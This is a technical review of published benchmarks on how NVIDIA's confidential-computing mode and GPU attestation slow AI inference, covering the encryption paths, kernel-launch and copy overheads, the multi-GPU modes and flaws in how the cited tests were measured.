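# The measured performance cost of confidential computing and attestation on AI accelerators

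## What confidential mode changes and how its cost is counted

Confidential computing lets someone run a program on another party's computer without the computer's operator being able to read the program's data or alter its code. The protection comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of a processor that hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a report on its identity, firmware and configuration, and a remote party checks the report before sending anything secret. Early products covered only CPUs. NVIDIA, the leading maker of the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models, released a confidential mode for its Hopper data-center GPUs in 2023, and its *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the later Blackwell and Rubin generations as supporting it too. With the mode on, a GPU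 serves one isolated virtual machine, and most data entering or leaving the chip is encrypted, which takes extra time.

Some companies already accept this slowdown on all their traffic. Tinfoil, which sells private access to AI models, runs every model inside a hardware enclave, so the slowdown affects every token it serves (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads or writes) (Verma and Drean, 2026, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*). The Canadian company Cohere now builds its single-tenant service on confidential computing (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see*). Proposals to govern AI chips through hardware features would reuse the same parts. NVIDIA has built an optional check on a chip's location that uses the GPU's confidential computing features (Free Malaysia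 Today, 2025, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*). Customers who want privacy may gladly accept a slowdown, but the owner of a chip under a governance rule might bear it all day without any benefit.

### The path of one request

A chatbot's model runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts so that the host cannot read it, using either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode requires one of the two. The design treats the host's administrators, its hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and anyone who taps the wires between chips as potential attackers. A user's question arrives over an ordinary encrypted network connection and enters the virtual machine's private memory, where the CPU's memory controller encrypts it with a key unique to that virtual machine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and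 Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in its reconstruction of NVIDIA's largely undocumented system.

On an ordinary machine, the GPU would fetch the data itself by direct memory access, which bypasses the CPU. It can't do this with a confidential virtual machine, which keeps devices out of its private memory. Instead, the driver, the software through which the virtual machine controls its GPU, encrypts the data on a CPU core with a session key that it shares with the GPU. It places the result in a bounce buffer, which is shared staging memory that the host can see but cannot decipher. A copy engine on the GPU then pulls the data across PCIe, the bus between CPU and GPU, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into GPU memory. The copy engine has its own encryption circuits, whereas the CPU encrypts in software.

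*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) identifies the cipher as AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. The cipher attaches an authentication tag to each message, and both ends keep a running count of messages so that an attacker cannot record an old one and send it again. The count also puts messages into a strict order, which is awkward for software designed to send many at once.

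Commands also take the detour. The CPU sends work to the GPU mostly as kernel launches, each of which starts one function on the GPU. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) lists command buffers, synchronization signals and exception metadata among the data that the GPU and the virtual machine encrypt when they exchange it. Gu and colleagues could observe much of this protection in the open-source parts of the driver. CUDA, the NVIDIA platform through which applications launch kernels, is closed, so they had to infer its protection from the keys that the software requested.

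In confidential mode, the GPU's cores still run unencrypted code on unencrypted data, and its memory holds plaintext. According to Nertney, NVIDIA reasoned that common physical attack tools cannot reach this memory because it sits in the same package as the processor. Inside the GPU, an access firewall takes the place of encryption. Gu and colleagues tested part of this firewall on an H100, a Hopper GPU, by reading the entire 16-megabyte window through which a host normally inspects the control registers. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value. With it on, 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and nearly all the rest returned zero. The firewall also blocks the host from the protected region of GPU memory. Because the GPU's memory is unencrypted, there is little reason to expect arithmetic to slow down, and the overhead should lie almost entirely in the links.

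The answer returns by the same route. The GPU encrypts each new token and writes it to the bounce buffer, the driver decrypts it into private memory, and the virtual machine sends it on to the user. (TDISP, a standard that lets a device join the confidential virtual machine directly, would remove the detour in both directions.)

The protection is incomplete. Gu and colleagues found that the host can still read the headers of messages to the GPU's control processor, and that the duration of some transfers reveals their size. They recommend encrypting the headers and either making the timing constant or adding noise to it. Each change would probably add some work per message, which present measurements leave out because they cover the protection as NVIDIA ships it. The design isn't intended to prevent denial of service or sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe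 it.

### The three modes

Large models need several GPUs. These exchange data through switch chips called NVSwitches, using NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. NVIDIA has handled this traffic differently in each generation.

| Mode | GPUs in one confidential virtual machine | CPU–GPU traffic | GPU–GPU traffic | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-GPU (Hopper and Blackwell) | 1 | Encrypted | None | Not used |
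| Protected PCIe (Hopper) | All 8 in the server | Encrypted | Plaintext | Trusted |
| Multi-GPU (Blackwell) | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not trusted |

Nertney's 2023 paper still described encrypted transfers between Hopper GPUs. For the general release of Protected PCIe, NVIDIA removed the NVLink encryption to improve performance and extended attestation to the four switches. The mode is safe only if one customer holds the whole server, since anyone else on the same switches might be able to read the traffic. A customer who needs three Hopper GPUs in one confidential machine therefore has to take all eight, a cost that speed comparisons don't measure.

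Blackwell relaxes the rule. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) shows that its multi-GPU mode encrypts NVLink, and that several customers can share a server of eight B300s, a Blackwell GPU, in groups of one, two, four or eight. An NVSwitch can normally add up partial results from several GPUs as they pass through, but in this mode it handles only ciphertext and can't do arithmetic on it. Verma and Drean report that confidential mode on Blackwell turns this feature off, so the GPUs must do the additions themselves. Yin and Wang also note that the attestation evidence a customer receives does not yet cover the switches' routing tables or the host software that manages the switches.

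The available modes depend on the chip. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists both single- and multi-GPU operation for the B200, another Blackwell part, but only single-GPU operation for the RTX Pro 6000. It also requires operators to configure every GPU on a host for confidential computing, so they cannot use the mode for one sensitive job and run the host's other GPUs at full speed. In October 2026 NVIDIA added Confidential Bare Metal, an option for sensitive workloads on dedicated servers, according to 新浪网's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The tests by Verma and Drean and by Yin and Wang came before this option and used virtual machines.

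### How often a language model crosses the links

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each dependent on the one before. Each decode step sends a little control data to the GPU, runs the model and returns a token, so decode involves many small transfers. Verma and Drean estimate that each step also involves hundreds to thousands of kernel launches.

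CUDA graphs reduce the number of crossings. A CUDA graph is a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU can replay with a single command, which takes one crossing instead of hundreds. Running without graphs, one launch at a time, is called eager mode. Most serving software uses graphs by default, but some research tools that inspect a model's inner workings cannot use them.

In a simple model, a decode step takes *c* milliseconds with confidential mode off, and the crossings add a fixed *k* milliseconds with it on, so the step becomes longer by the fraction *k*/*c*. To use invented numbers, if *k* is 2 and *c* is 10, the step takes 20% longer. Serving many users in one batch adds arithmetic to each step without a matching rise in crossings, so if *c* rises to 40, the same 2 milliseconds adds only 5%. A GPU twice as fast cuts *c* from 10 to 5 and raises the slowdown to 40%, even though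 the encryption is no worse. Yin and Wang give the same explanation for why a fast Blackwell chip lost more performance than a slower one.

Splitting a model across GPUs adds crossings between them, and the method of splitting decides how many:

- Tensor parallelism splits every layer, so each GPU computes part of each result. The GPUs must combine their parts after both main blocks of every layer, in an operation called an all-reduce, many times for every token.
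- Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only a few of many specialized sub-networks, the experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, and tokens travel to the right GPU and back.
- Data parallelism gives each GPU, or each group of GPUs, a full copy of the model and its own share of the requests. The copies have no need to exchange data while serving. In training they must agree on a combined update once per step.

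Tensor parallelism is therefore the most sensitive to any fixed overhead per exchange, and on Blackwell it also loses the most performance when the switches no longer sum partial results.

### The steps of attestation

Attestation happens before any of this traffic begins. The host first switches the GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU's firmware wipes its memory and raises the firewall. The driver and the GPU then agree on a shared secret by a Diffie–Hellman exchange, a method that works even when others can read every message. All the session keys derive from that secret. The check itself, as Nertney and Gu and colleagues lay it out, runs as follows:

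1. A verifier generates a random number of at least 128 bits and sends it to the GPU. The GPU must include the number in its report, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
2. The GPU returns the report with its certificates. The report holds 64 records, each with a cryptographic fingerprint of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture.
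3. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one, and it asks an NVIDIA service whether anyone has revoked a certificate along the chain.
4. It downloads NVIDIA's list of approved fingerprints for that driver and firmware and compares them with the report. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
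5. The party that wanted the assurance applies its own policy to the result. If it is satisfied, the GPU moves to a ready state, CUDA programs can start, and the party can release secrets such as the key to a model's weights.

The verifier may run inside the virtual machine or at a remote service, and the CPU supplies its own report for the same purpose. A local verifier still depends on NVIDIA, because it gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA's service, according to *GPU attestation*, the documentation for Intel's competing verification service.

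NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup that adds no delay to individual requests. On that description, attestation time counts once per launch, whereas link encryption adds time to every step.

### Measures and conversions

Three measures recur in the published tests. Throughput is the rate of output, usually in tokens per second. Time to first token is the wait before an answer begins, most of which is spent on prefill. Time per output token, sometimes called inter-token latency, is the average interval between later tokens and reflects decode speed.

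Throughput loss, *o*, is one minus the ratio of throughput with confidential mode on to throughput with it off. The fraction of throughput kept is 1 − *o*, so a report of 0.82× kept means an 18% loss. The percentage of extra hardware needed to make up for a loss is larger than the loss itself. If *N* accelerators met demand before, and each now delivers 1 − *o* of its former throughput, the operator needs *N*/(1 − *o*) accelerators. That is an increase of *o*/(1 − *o*), so a 20% loss requires 25% more accelerators.

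Latency figures need a different conversion. If each step takes a fraction *d* longer and yields the same number of tokens, throughput falls to 1/(1 + *d*) of its old value, so the throughput loss is *o* = *d*/(1 + *d*). If steps take 13% longer, for example, throughput falls by 11.5%. Substituting this *o* into the hardware formula gives *d*, so the percentage increase in step time equals the percentage of extra accelerators needed.

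| Throughput loss | Longer step, or extra accelerators |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 11.1% |
| 20% | 25.0% |
| 30% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 100.0% |

The two columns are nearly interchangeable below about 5%, but at the high end, confusing them can cause an error of a factor of two.

Measured changes in latency and throughput match the formula only roughly. In one of Verma and Drean's tests on eight GPUs, inter-token latency rose by 49%, which implies a 33% throughput loss, but they measured 30%. In their worst case, latency rose by 118%, which implies a 54% loss, but they measured 48%. Some of the gap may arise because the latency figures are medians and the throughput figures are averages. NVIDIA's results table puts a minus sign before its changes in time per output token, which would literally mean faster output. Throughput fell in the same rows, so the sign must mean a loss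 of performance.

The hardware formula assumes a fleet that already runs at capacity. A service with idle GPUs can make up for lost throughput without buying more, but its users get slower answers. Time to first token doesn't convert to a fixed amount of hardware, because part of it may be time spent waiting. The effect of extra startup time depends on how long each run lasts. Five extra minutes once a day take up 0.35% of machine time, but five extra minutes before every half-hour job would take up about a seventh.

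### What a paired test compares

Nearly all the useful evidence comes from paired tests. The experimenter runs the same model with the same requests on the same hardware and software twice, once with confidential mode off and once with it on, and attributes the difference to the mode. NVIDIA's test on an eight-GPU B300 server is typical. It served one large model, Qwen 3.5, at seven load levels from 4 to 256 simultaneous requests and with two prompt lengths, and it recorded throughput per GPU, time to first token and time per output token in each setting. Because of the *k*/*c* relation above, testing at only one load level could make the slowdown look negligible or very large.

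Turning on confidential mode usually changes more than the GPU setting. Verma and Drean state that their switch changes the entire confidential stack, including both the GPU mode and Intel TDX memory encryption. Yin and Wang also switched both when they compared a confidential virtual machine with a plain one on the same physical H200, a Hopper GPU. This comparison is right for a buyer who wants the whole protection, because the GPU mode needs the CPU's help anyway, but it cannot show how much of the performance loss comes from the CPU side. A governance feature that used only some of these parts might reduce performance by less than the combined figure, but an on/off test cannot show how much less. Using a plain virtual machine as the baseline also leaves out any performance an operator loses by moving from bare metal to a virtual machine.

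The result depends on the software as much as on the chip. An inference engine is the program that batches requests and schedules their work on the GPU. The common engines (vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM) differ in how often they send data across the links and whether they wait for each transfer. NVIDIA has adapted SGLang and TensorRT-LLM to confidential mode. Tests of the same GPU with an adapted and an unadapted engine can produce widely different results that are both valid.

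Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing. This makes the cause of a performance loss harder to find than its size. NVIDIA has a developer setting that keeps the encrypted paths but turns the counters back on. Some results also rest on single runs. Verma and Drean generally made one inference run per setting in each mode, and Yin and Wang describe their headline B300 numbers as single executions that can support large effects but not small differences. A 25% loss measured this way is probably real, but a 2% loss could be ordinary variation between runs.

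## Tests of single operations: computing, copying, launching and linking

Microbenchmarks time one operation at a time, such as a copy or a kernel launch, without serving software. They show which operations confidential mode slows and by how much, but not how often a real workload performs them. Four teams have published microbenchmarks. Yang, Sonji and Jog (2025) provide the earlier baseline, measured on an H100, in *Dissecting Performance Overheads of Confidential Computing on GPU-based Systems*. In 2026, Yin and Wang tested two Blackwell chips and an H200, Verma and Drean tested the B300 and the H200, and Asad and Grunseid tested the B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. All four teams used Intel TDX, so the figures may not hold for AMD's SEV-SNP.

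| Operation | GPU | Mode off | Mode on | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing: one large matrix multiplication | B300 | 1,573.7 TFLOPS | 1,569.8 TFLOPS | 0.2% lower | Yin and Wang |
| Computing: 96,000 multiplications in one CUDA graph | B300 | 7,029 ms | 7,038 ms | 0.1% longer | Yin and Wang |
| Computing: access to GPU memory | B300 | 3,156 GB/s | 2,879 GB/s | 9% lower | Yin and Wang |
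| Computing: mean kernel running time | H100 | – | – | 0.5% longer | Yang and colleagues |
| Copying: CPU to GPU, one context | B300 | 55.5 GB/s | 11.3 GB/s | 80% lower | Yin and Wang |
| Copying: CPU to GPU, one context | H200 | 55.3 GB/s | 10.0 GB/s | 82% lower | Yin and Wang |
| Copying: CPU to GPU, several processes | B300 | 55.6 GB/s | 34.2 GB/s | 38% lower | Yin and Wang |
| Copying: CPU to GPU, ordinary memory | B300 | 19.2 GB/s | 15.0 GB/s | 22% lower | Verma and Drean |
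| Copying: 32 bytes, GPU to CPU | Blackwell | 17 µs | 40 µs | 2.4 times as long | Yin and Wang |
| Copying: mean copy time | H100 | – | – | 5.8 times as long | Yang and colleagues |
| Launching: one kernel | B200 | 3.45 µs | 15.7 µs | 4.6 times as long | Asad and Grunseid |
| Launching: one kernel | B300 | 7.4 µs | 26 µs | 3.5 times as long | Verma and Drean |
| Launching: one kernel and waiting for its result | B300 | 14 µs | 55 µs | 3.9 times as long | Verma and Drean |
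| Launching: mean launch | H100 | – | – | 1.42 times as long | Yang and colleagues |
| Linking: large write by copy engines | B200 | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | 11% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Linking: large write by GPU cores | B200 | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | 18% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Linking: all-reduce | B200 | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 16% lower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Linking: short write | B200 | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long | Asad and Grunseid |

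(A TFLOPS is a trillion arithmetic operations per second.)

Confidential computing barely slows arithmetic, as its design would suggest. The chained test on the B300, which kept the GPU busy for seven seconds without contacting the CPU, took 0.1% longer. On the H100, kernels from a range of standard benchmark programs took 0.48% longer on average when they did not use unified memory, which fetches data from the CPU on demand.

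The 9% drop in memory access is harder to explain, because confidential mode does not encrypt GPU memory. Yin and Wang call the drop modest but describe the GPU's memory as running at normal speed. The chained test read 6.4 GB of weights from the same memory without a visible loss, although the time spent on arithmetic could have hidden one. Asad and Grunseid found that in confidential mode the driver also reserves a fixed 700 MB of memory on a B200, about 0.4% of the 183 GB available.

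### Large copies

A CUDA context is a program's private session on the GPU. Within it, the program can open several queues, called streams. Copies in different streams normally overlap, but in confidential mode they do not. On an RTX Pro 6000, Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB/s in one context however many streams they opened. With 24 contexts, the total rose to about 35 GB/s. On the B300, running several processes, each with its own context, recovered 62% of normal bandwidth to the GPU and 70% from it. Yin and Wang infer that all the copies in a context share a small, fixed set of secure channels. However, creating eight extra contexts took 5.2 seconds and destroying them took 3.9 seconds.

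More CPU threads don't help either. In a single context on the B200, Asad and Grunseid measured 10.2 GB/s with one thread and with four, but only 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. They conclude that encryption can scale only across GPUs. That seems too strong, since Yin and Wang scaled it with several contexts on one GPU.

Measurements of a single context's bandwidth vary by a factor of two or three. Asad and Grunseid report about 10 GB/s in one test and 3.5 GB/s in another, and Verma and Drean give a range of 4 to 11 GB/s. On the Pro 6000, Yin and Wang measured about 5 GB/s with one test program and 11.5 GB/s with another. The 80% loss in the table is therefore near the best case for a single context.

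A program can normally request an asynchronous copy and carry on with other work, but Yin and Wang found that in confidential mode the request blocks the CPU thread until the transfer finishes. NVIDIA confirms that many of these copies become effectively synchronous. Even a tiny copy can therefore delay everything queued behind it, which matters a great deal in language-model serving.

### Pinned memory and the staging buffer

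Some of the disagreement about copy speed may come from the type of CPU memory. Programs that need fast copies usually use pinned memory, which the operating system does not move, so the GPU can read it directly. Copies from ordinary, or pageable, memory need an extra step, which slows them even without encryption. In *Towards GPU Passthrough in Intel TDX*, Sato, Uranami and colleagues found that copies from pageable memory reached only 50 to 75% of pinned speed on an older NVIDIA card.

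The teams disagree about what happens to this advantage in confidential mode:

- On the H100, Yang and colleagues found that both types of memory ran at nearly the same speed.
- On the B300, Verma and Drean found that the order reversed. Pinned memory kept about 20% of its speed and pageable memory kept 78%, which made pageable memory the faster choice.
- Asad and Grunseid state that confidential virtual machines don't support pinned buffers at all, so asking for them brings no benefit.

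An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Memory Allocation and Data Copy in CC Mode*, partly reconciles these accounts. A request for pinned memory still succeeds, but NVIDIA's unified-memory driver then manages that memory and does the encryption. For ordinary memory, the CUDA driver inside the application does the encryption. Because the two types take separate software paths, NVIDIA can speed up one without the other. Yang and colleagues saw a sign of these separate paths on the H100, where NVIDIA's profiler labeled copies from pinned memory as "Managed". Their driver was also much older than the one on the B300 (version 550 against 595), so both speed comparisons may be right for the driver versions tested.

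The apparent loss depends on the type of memory used. A program that already used ordinary memory would lose 22% of its copy bandwidth on the B300. If a program used pinned memory and then switched to the best available path, its bandwidth would fall by 73%, from 55.7 to 15.0 GB/s.

GPU copies appear to use the NVIDIA driver's own bounce buffers rather than SWIOTLB, the Linux kernel's general-purpose staging memory. Asad and Grunseid watched a tracepoint that fires whenever the kernel uses SWIOTLB, and it fired for disk and network traffic but never for the GPU. During 8.25 GiB of copies from the GPU, they also recorded 17,505 decryption calls of about 517 KB each, which matches the size of the driver's buffers. Gu and colleagues also observed the driver allocating its own staging memory for some transfers. Verma and Drean give SWIOTLB as an example of where GPU data is staged, but Asad and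 Grunseid's direct test is better evidence. It implies that enlarging SWIOTLB would not speed up GPU copies.

### Is the cipher the limit?

A CPU core encrypts the data in software, but two ablations (experiments that disable one component) by Yin and Wang suggest that raw cipher speed is not the bottleneck. They first turned off the CPU's special instructions for AES in OpenSSL, the encryption library. Two-way copy bandwidth fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB/s, which confirms that the CPU's encryption is part of the path. But when they turned off only the wider versions of those instructions, which process several blocks at once, bandwidth fell by just 3.4%. The drop should have been much larger if cipher speed were the bottleneck.

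The 40.4 GB/s in that test is well above the roughly 23 GB/s that one context delivers in both directions combined, so the ablations probably reflect several contexts running at once. Encryption matters more for a single large copy. Asad and Grunseid found that one core of their CPU could encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, while copies ran at about 10 GB/s. Encryption kept the core busy 77% of the time during 64 MB copies. They attribute this limit to NVIDIA's software, which runs each GPU's secure session on a single core. During decode, when transfers are small, encryption used only 0.5% of the CPU's time.

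The H100 baseline was much closer to the limit set by encryption speed. Yang and colleagues measured copies at up to 3.03 GB/s on a CPU that could encrypt 3.36 GB/s per core. They fixed the processor at 2.1 GHz to keep the results stable. The H200, from the same GPU generation, copied at 10 GB/s on a different host, so faster CPUs and newer software probably account for most of the improvement since the 2025 baseline. A system that needed only to detect tampering could copy data faster than one that also encrypts it, because the authentication part of the cipher alone ran at up to 8.9 GB/s.

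### The fixed cost of a small copy

The time a small copy takes barely depends on the amount of data. Published estimates of the fixed setup time range from 3 to 6 µs (Asad and Grunseid) to about 330 µs (Yin and Wang).

The lower figure covers only the time spent in the encryption library, and the whole copy takes longer. In the same test, a 4 KB copy ran at 0.13 GB/s, which works out to about 32 µs, and a 64 KB copy ran at 1.86 GB/s, or about 35 µs. Yin and Wang timed 32-byte copies at 40 µs on Blackwell and 35 µs on the H200. A small copy thus takes roughly 30 to 40 µs on three kinds of GPU, and confidential mode accounts for perhaps 20 µs of that.

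The 330 µs figure doesn't fit these results, since a copy that finishes in 40 µs cannot include a 330 µs setup. The 330 µs estimate is for copies to the GPU and the 32-byte test copied from it, but the B200 copies to the GPU took only about 32 to 35 µs. Yin and Wang inferred the 330 µs figure from timings inside the virtual machine and from a software profile, without tracing the driver or the copy engine.

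That profile covered vLLM, which NVIDIA had not adapted to confidential mode. Copies into already allocated memory took 31 µs instead of 25, while calls that allocated new memory and then copied into it took 1,389 µs instead of 32. Yang and colleagues found that allocating GPU memory on the H100 took 5.7 times as long in confidential mode and freeing it took 10.5 times as long. But when Yin and Wang changed vLLM to reuse its buffers, the decode step got no faster. The slow calls may have spent most of their time waiting for other transfers to finish. If so, the 330 µs includes some of that waiting, and multiplying it by a number of copies would overstate the slowdown.

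### Kernel launches

Confidential computing adds 12 µs to a kernel launch on the B200 and about 19 µs on the B300, even though a launch carries very little data. Asad and Grunseid report the B200 increase as 3.5 times, which is the added time divided by the original time. The full launch takes 4.6 times as long. Waiting for the GPU to finish work already submitted takes almost no longer (1.67 µs against 1.62), so the added time comes from submitting the work.

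Blackwell launches slow down further in a multi-GPU confidential machine. Asad and Grunseid measured about 31 µs per launch in an eight-GPU group and suggest that the overhead grows with group size. Verma and Drean found that the overhead doubled abruptly between one GPU and two, which suggests instead that the multi-GPU mode adds a fixed overhead. Hopper showed no such jump, and its launches took only about 2.0 times as long as normal.

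Nobody has established what causes the extra microseconds. Yang and colleagues attribute them to hypercalls, which are requests from the virtual machine to the hypervisor. They profiled one launch and found the driver allocating a bounce buffer and converting private memory into shared memory. Sato and colleagues explain why that conversion is slow on Intel's system: the guest has to exit the virtual machine twice so that the hypervisor and Intel's security module can approve it, whereas an AMD guest can make the change itself. But Yang and colleagues also found that the first few launches of a kernel are far slower than later ones, so hypercalls may explain those first launches better than the steady 12 µs.

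Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to encrypted messages sent to the GPU's control processor, based on a trace of system calls. They also cite Gu and colleagues for the same structure, but this is weak support. Gu and colleagues found that the control processor communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, and that CUDA rarely calls this driver once a program is running. They could not see CUDA's launch path.

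They could, however, trace how the unified-memory driver submits its work, and they suspect that CUDA does something similar. The driver encrypts a list of commands and leaves it in the staging buffer. A channel on the GPU decrypts a short set of launch instructions, which then decrypt the commands and pass them to another engine. A second channel then resets the first for the next launch. These steps would add a fixed delay to every launch, regardless of the launch's size. Verma and Drean observed that most of the added time came from setup before encryption, and they expect NVIDIA to be able to fix it.

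### Predicting decode time from a launch count

Asad and Grunseid turn the launch cost into a simple model of decode. If the CPU submits *n* pieces of work in each step, then

added time per step ≈ *n* × 12 µs.

The paper checks its launch cost of 12.25 µs against vLLM serving a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to eight users on one B200. Throughput was 1,772 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 1,179 with it on. Each step produces one token for each of the eight users, so a step took 8/1,772 of a second, or 4.51 ms, with the mode off and 6.79 ms with it on, a difference of 2.28 ms. The paper puts vLLM's submissions at about 185 per step, which at 12.25 µs each come to about 2.27 ms.

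The agreement is circular. Asad and Grunseid got 185 by dividing the measured overhead of 2.28 ms by the overhead of a single launch, so multiplying 185 by the overhead per launch has to give 2.28 ms again. They expect many submissions because vLLM splits its CUDA graph at every attention layer, but they report no separate count.

The synthetic decode program offers a fairer test of the formula because its number of launches is known, at about 181 per step. Without graphs, confidential mode lengthened the step from 2,644 to 6,358 µs, an increase of 3,714 µs. That is 20.5 µs per launch, whereas the formula assumes 12 µs and would have predicted an increase of only about 2,200 µs. Applying 20.5 µs to the vLLM result would imply 111 submissions instead of 185. The program still supports the broader claim that launches add substantial time in confidential mode, because the increase fell to 89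 µs when one graph replaced them all.

Yin and Wang offer a different explanation for vLLM's slowdown on a B300. Their profiler counted 1,138 of the slow allocate-and-copy calls, each 1,357 µs longer than normal. The extra time accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds lost. This calculation is stronger because the count is independent of the total, even if much of each call was spent waiting. They also rule out launch overhead because turning off CUDA graphs slowed both modes equally.

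The other teams found the opposite. Verma and Drean report that running vLLM without graphs added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead, and Asad and Grunseid also measured a larger overhead without them. The three teams used different models and software versions, so launches could be the main source of overhead in some setups and blocked copies in others. Launch count alone is therefore not a safe basis for estimating the overhead of a new workload.

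### Links between GPUs

NVLink loses far less bandwidth than the path to the CPU. Large transfers between four B200s kept 88 to 89% of their speed when the dedicated copy engines moved the data, and about 82% when the GPUs' ordinary cores did. Verma and Drean measured 89% on the B300.

Collective operations, in which all the GPUs exchange data together, lose more bandwidth than Asad and Grunseid state. They give a 10% loss for both all-reduce and all-to-all, an exchange in which every GPU sends a different piece of data to each of the others. But in their own bandwidth figures, all-reduce fell from 185 to 156 GB/s, a loss of 15.7%, and all-to-all fell from 149 to 130 GB/s, a loss of 12.8%. On these figures, collectives lose slightly more than plain copy-engine transfers, even though Asad and Grunseid suggest that collectives hide some of the delay by overlapping transfers. Encryption may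 not be the only cause, since confidential mode also stops the switches from adding up partial results.

Confidential computing adds a fixed delay to small messages. A short write between B200s took 14.5 µs instead of 3.7 µs. On the B300, each exchange of up to 1 MB took 10 to 15 µs longer. The added delay can easily exceed the transfer time. Yin and Wang measured 510 GB/s between two B300s in a confidential machine, and at that speed a megabyte takes about 2 µs.

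Verma and Drean attribute the delay to setup work in the GPU's firmware, although they could not inspect that code. Encrypting the link doesn't seem to cause it, because they found nearly the same delay, 9 to 13 µs, on the H200, which sends NVLink traffic in plaintext. Removing NVLink encryption would therefore recover some bandwidth but leave most of the delay.

### Measurement traps

Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters and restricts CUDA's event timers, the usual way to time a kernel. Asad and Grunseid found that these timers can return negative durations. Testers have to use the GPU's global clock instead or time the whole program from outside.

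Broken timers can also make the software slower. Many inference libraries include an autotuner, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. If the timings are unreliable, it may keep a slower one, and the slowdown would then appear in a benchmark as if encryption had caused it. NVIDIA has changed the autotuner in FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels, to use the global clock.

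Confidential computing also limits profilers. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues* for Nsight Compute, its kernel profiler, profiling is not possible in any confidential computing mode. A second NVIDIA tool, Nsight Systems, still runs but automatically disables GPU tracing. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using NVIDIA's developer setting, so their launch times may differ somewhat from those in production. Asad and Grunseid traced individual submissions in a debug mode, found that it added overhead, and took their throughput figures from separate runs.

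Short tests can exaggerate the increase in launch time because the first few launches are so slow. The largest increase Yang and colleagues found, 5.31 times, came from a program with only ten launches; the average was 1.42 times.

An earlier test can also affect a GPU's later results. Asad and Grunseid found that running programs at the same time sometimes left a confidential GPU in a faulty state. It then reported 100% utilization and drew more power while doing less work. One early run showed a 16% loss on a workload whose real loss was 2%. They now reboot the system before every measurement.

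## Paired tests of language-model inference on one accelerator

A model that runs on one GPU sends nothing over NVLink, so confidential mode can slow it only on the path between CPU and GPU or through the CPU's memory encryption. Published throughput losses still range from zero to more than half. Early tests on Hopper found single-digit percentage losses. Later tests on Blackwell found losses ranging from unmeasurable to very large, and much of that variation is due to the inference engine.

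### Results on Hopper

Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, ran vLLM with three models on an H100 and an H200. They measured a performance loss from confidential computing of less than 7% for most typical queries. With one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.9% of its throughput on the H100 and 8.8% on the H200, while Phi-3 14B lost 4.6% and 6.2%. Time to first token rose by 18 to 26% for these two models, but this added only 5 to 11 ms, too little for users to notice.

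Zhu and colleagues' largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, lost no measurable speed on the H100 and 2.3% on the H200. This is weak evidence of low overhead in large models, because the 70B model ran very slowly. Compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on one GPU, it produced only 2.5 tokens per second on the H100, or one every 400 ms. Confidential mode added about 0.55 ms to the 8B model's 7.6 ms per token, and the same addition to 400 ms would be too small to detect. They also conclude that longer sequences bring the loss close to zero, but their figures barely support this. On the H100, the 8B model's loss fell only from 7.2% for short sequences to 6.7% for long ones.

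Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, got similar results with an AMD CPU. They rented H100s on Microsoft's Azure cloud, served Llama 2 7B with vLLM, and measured performance losses that fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. Azure rents confidential and ordinary machines as separate products, so this test compared two machines of similar design instead of turning confidential mode on and off on the same machine.

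A July 2026 test on Google Cloud found larger losses on the H100. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, ran two models with and without confidential mode on the same type of machine. They report that total throughput dropped by 17.7% for Mistral 7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but they divided the difference by the confidential rate, which gives the percentage of extra accelerators an operator would need to make up the loss. Measured against the normal rate, Mistral fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, a loss of 15.0%, and Qwen fell from 994 to 820, a loss of 17.5%.

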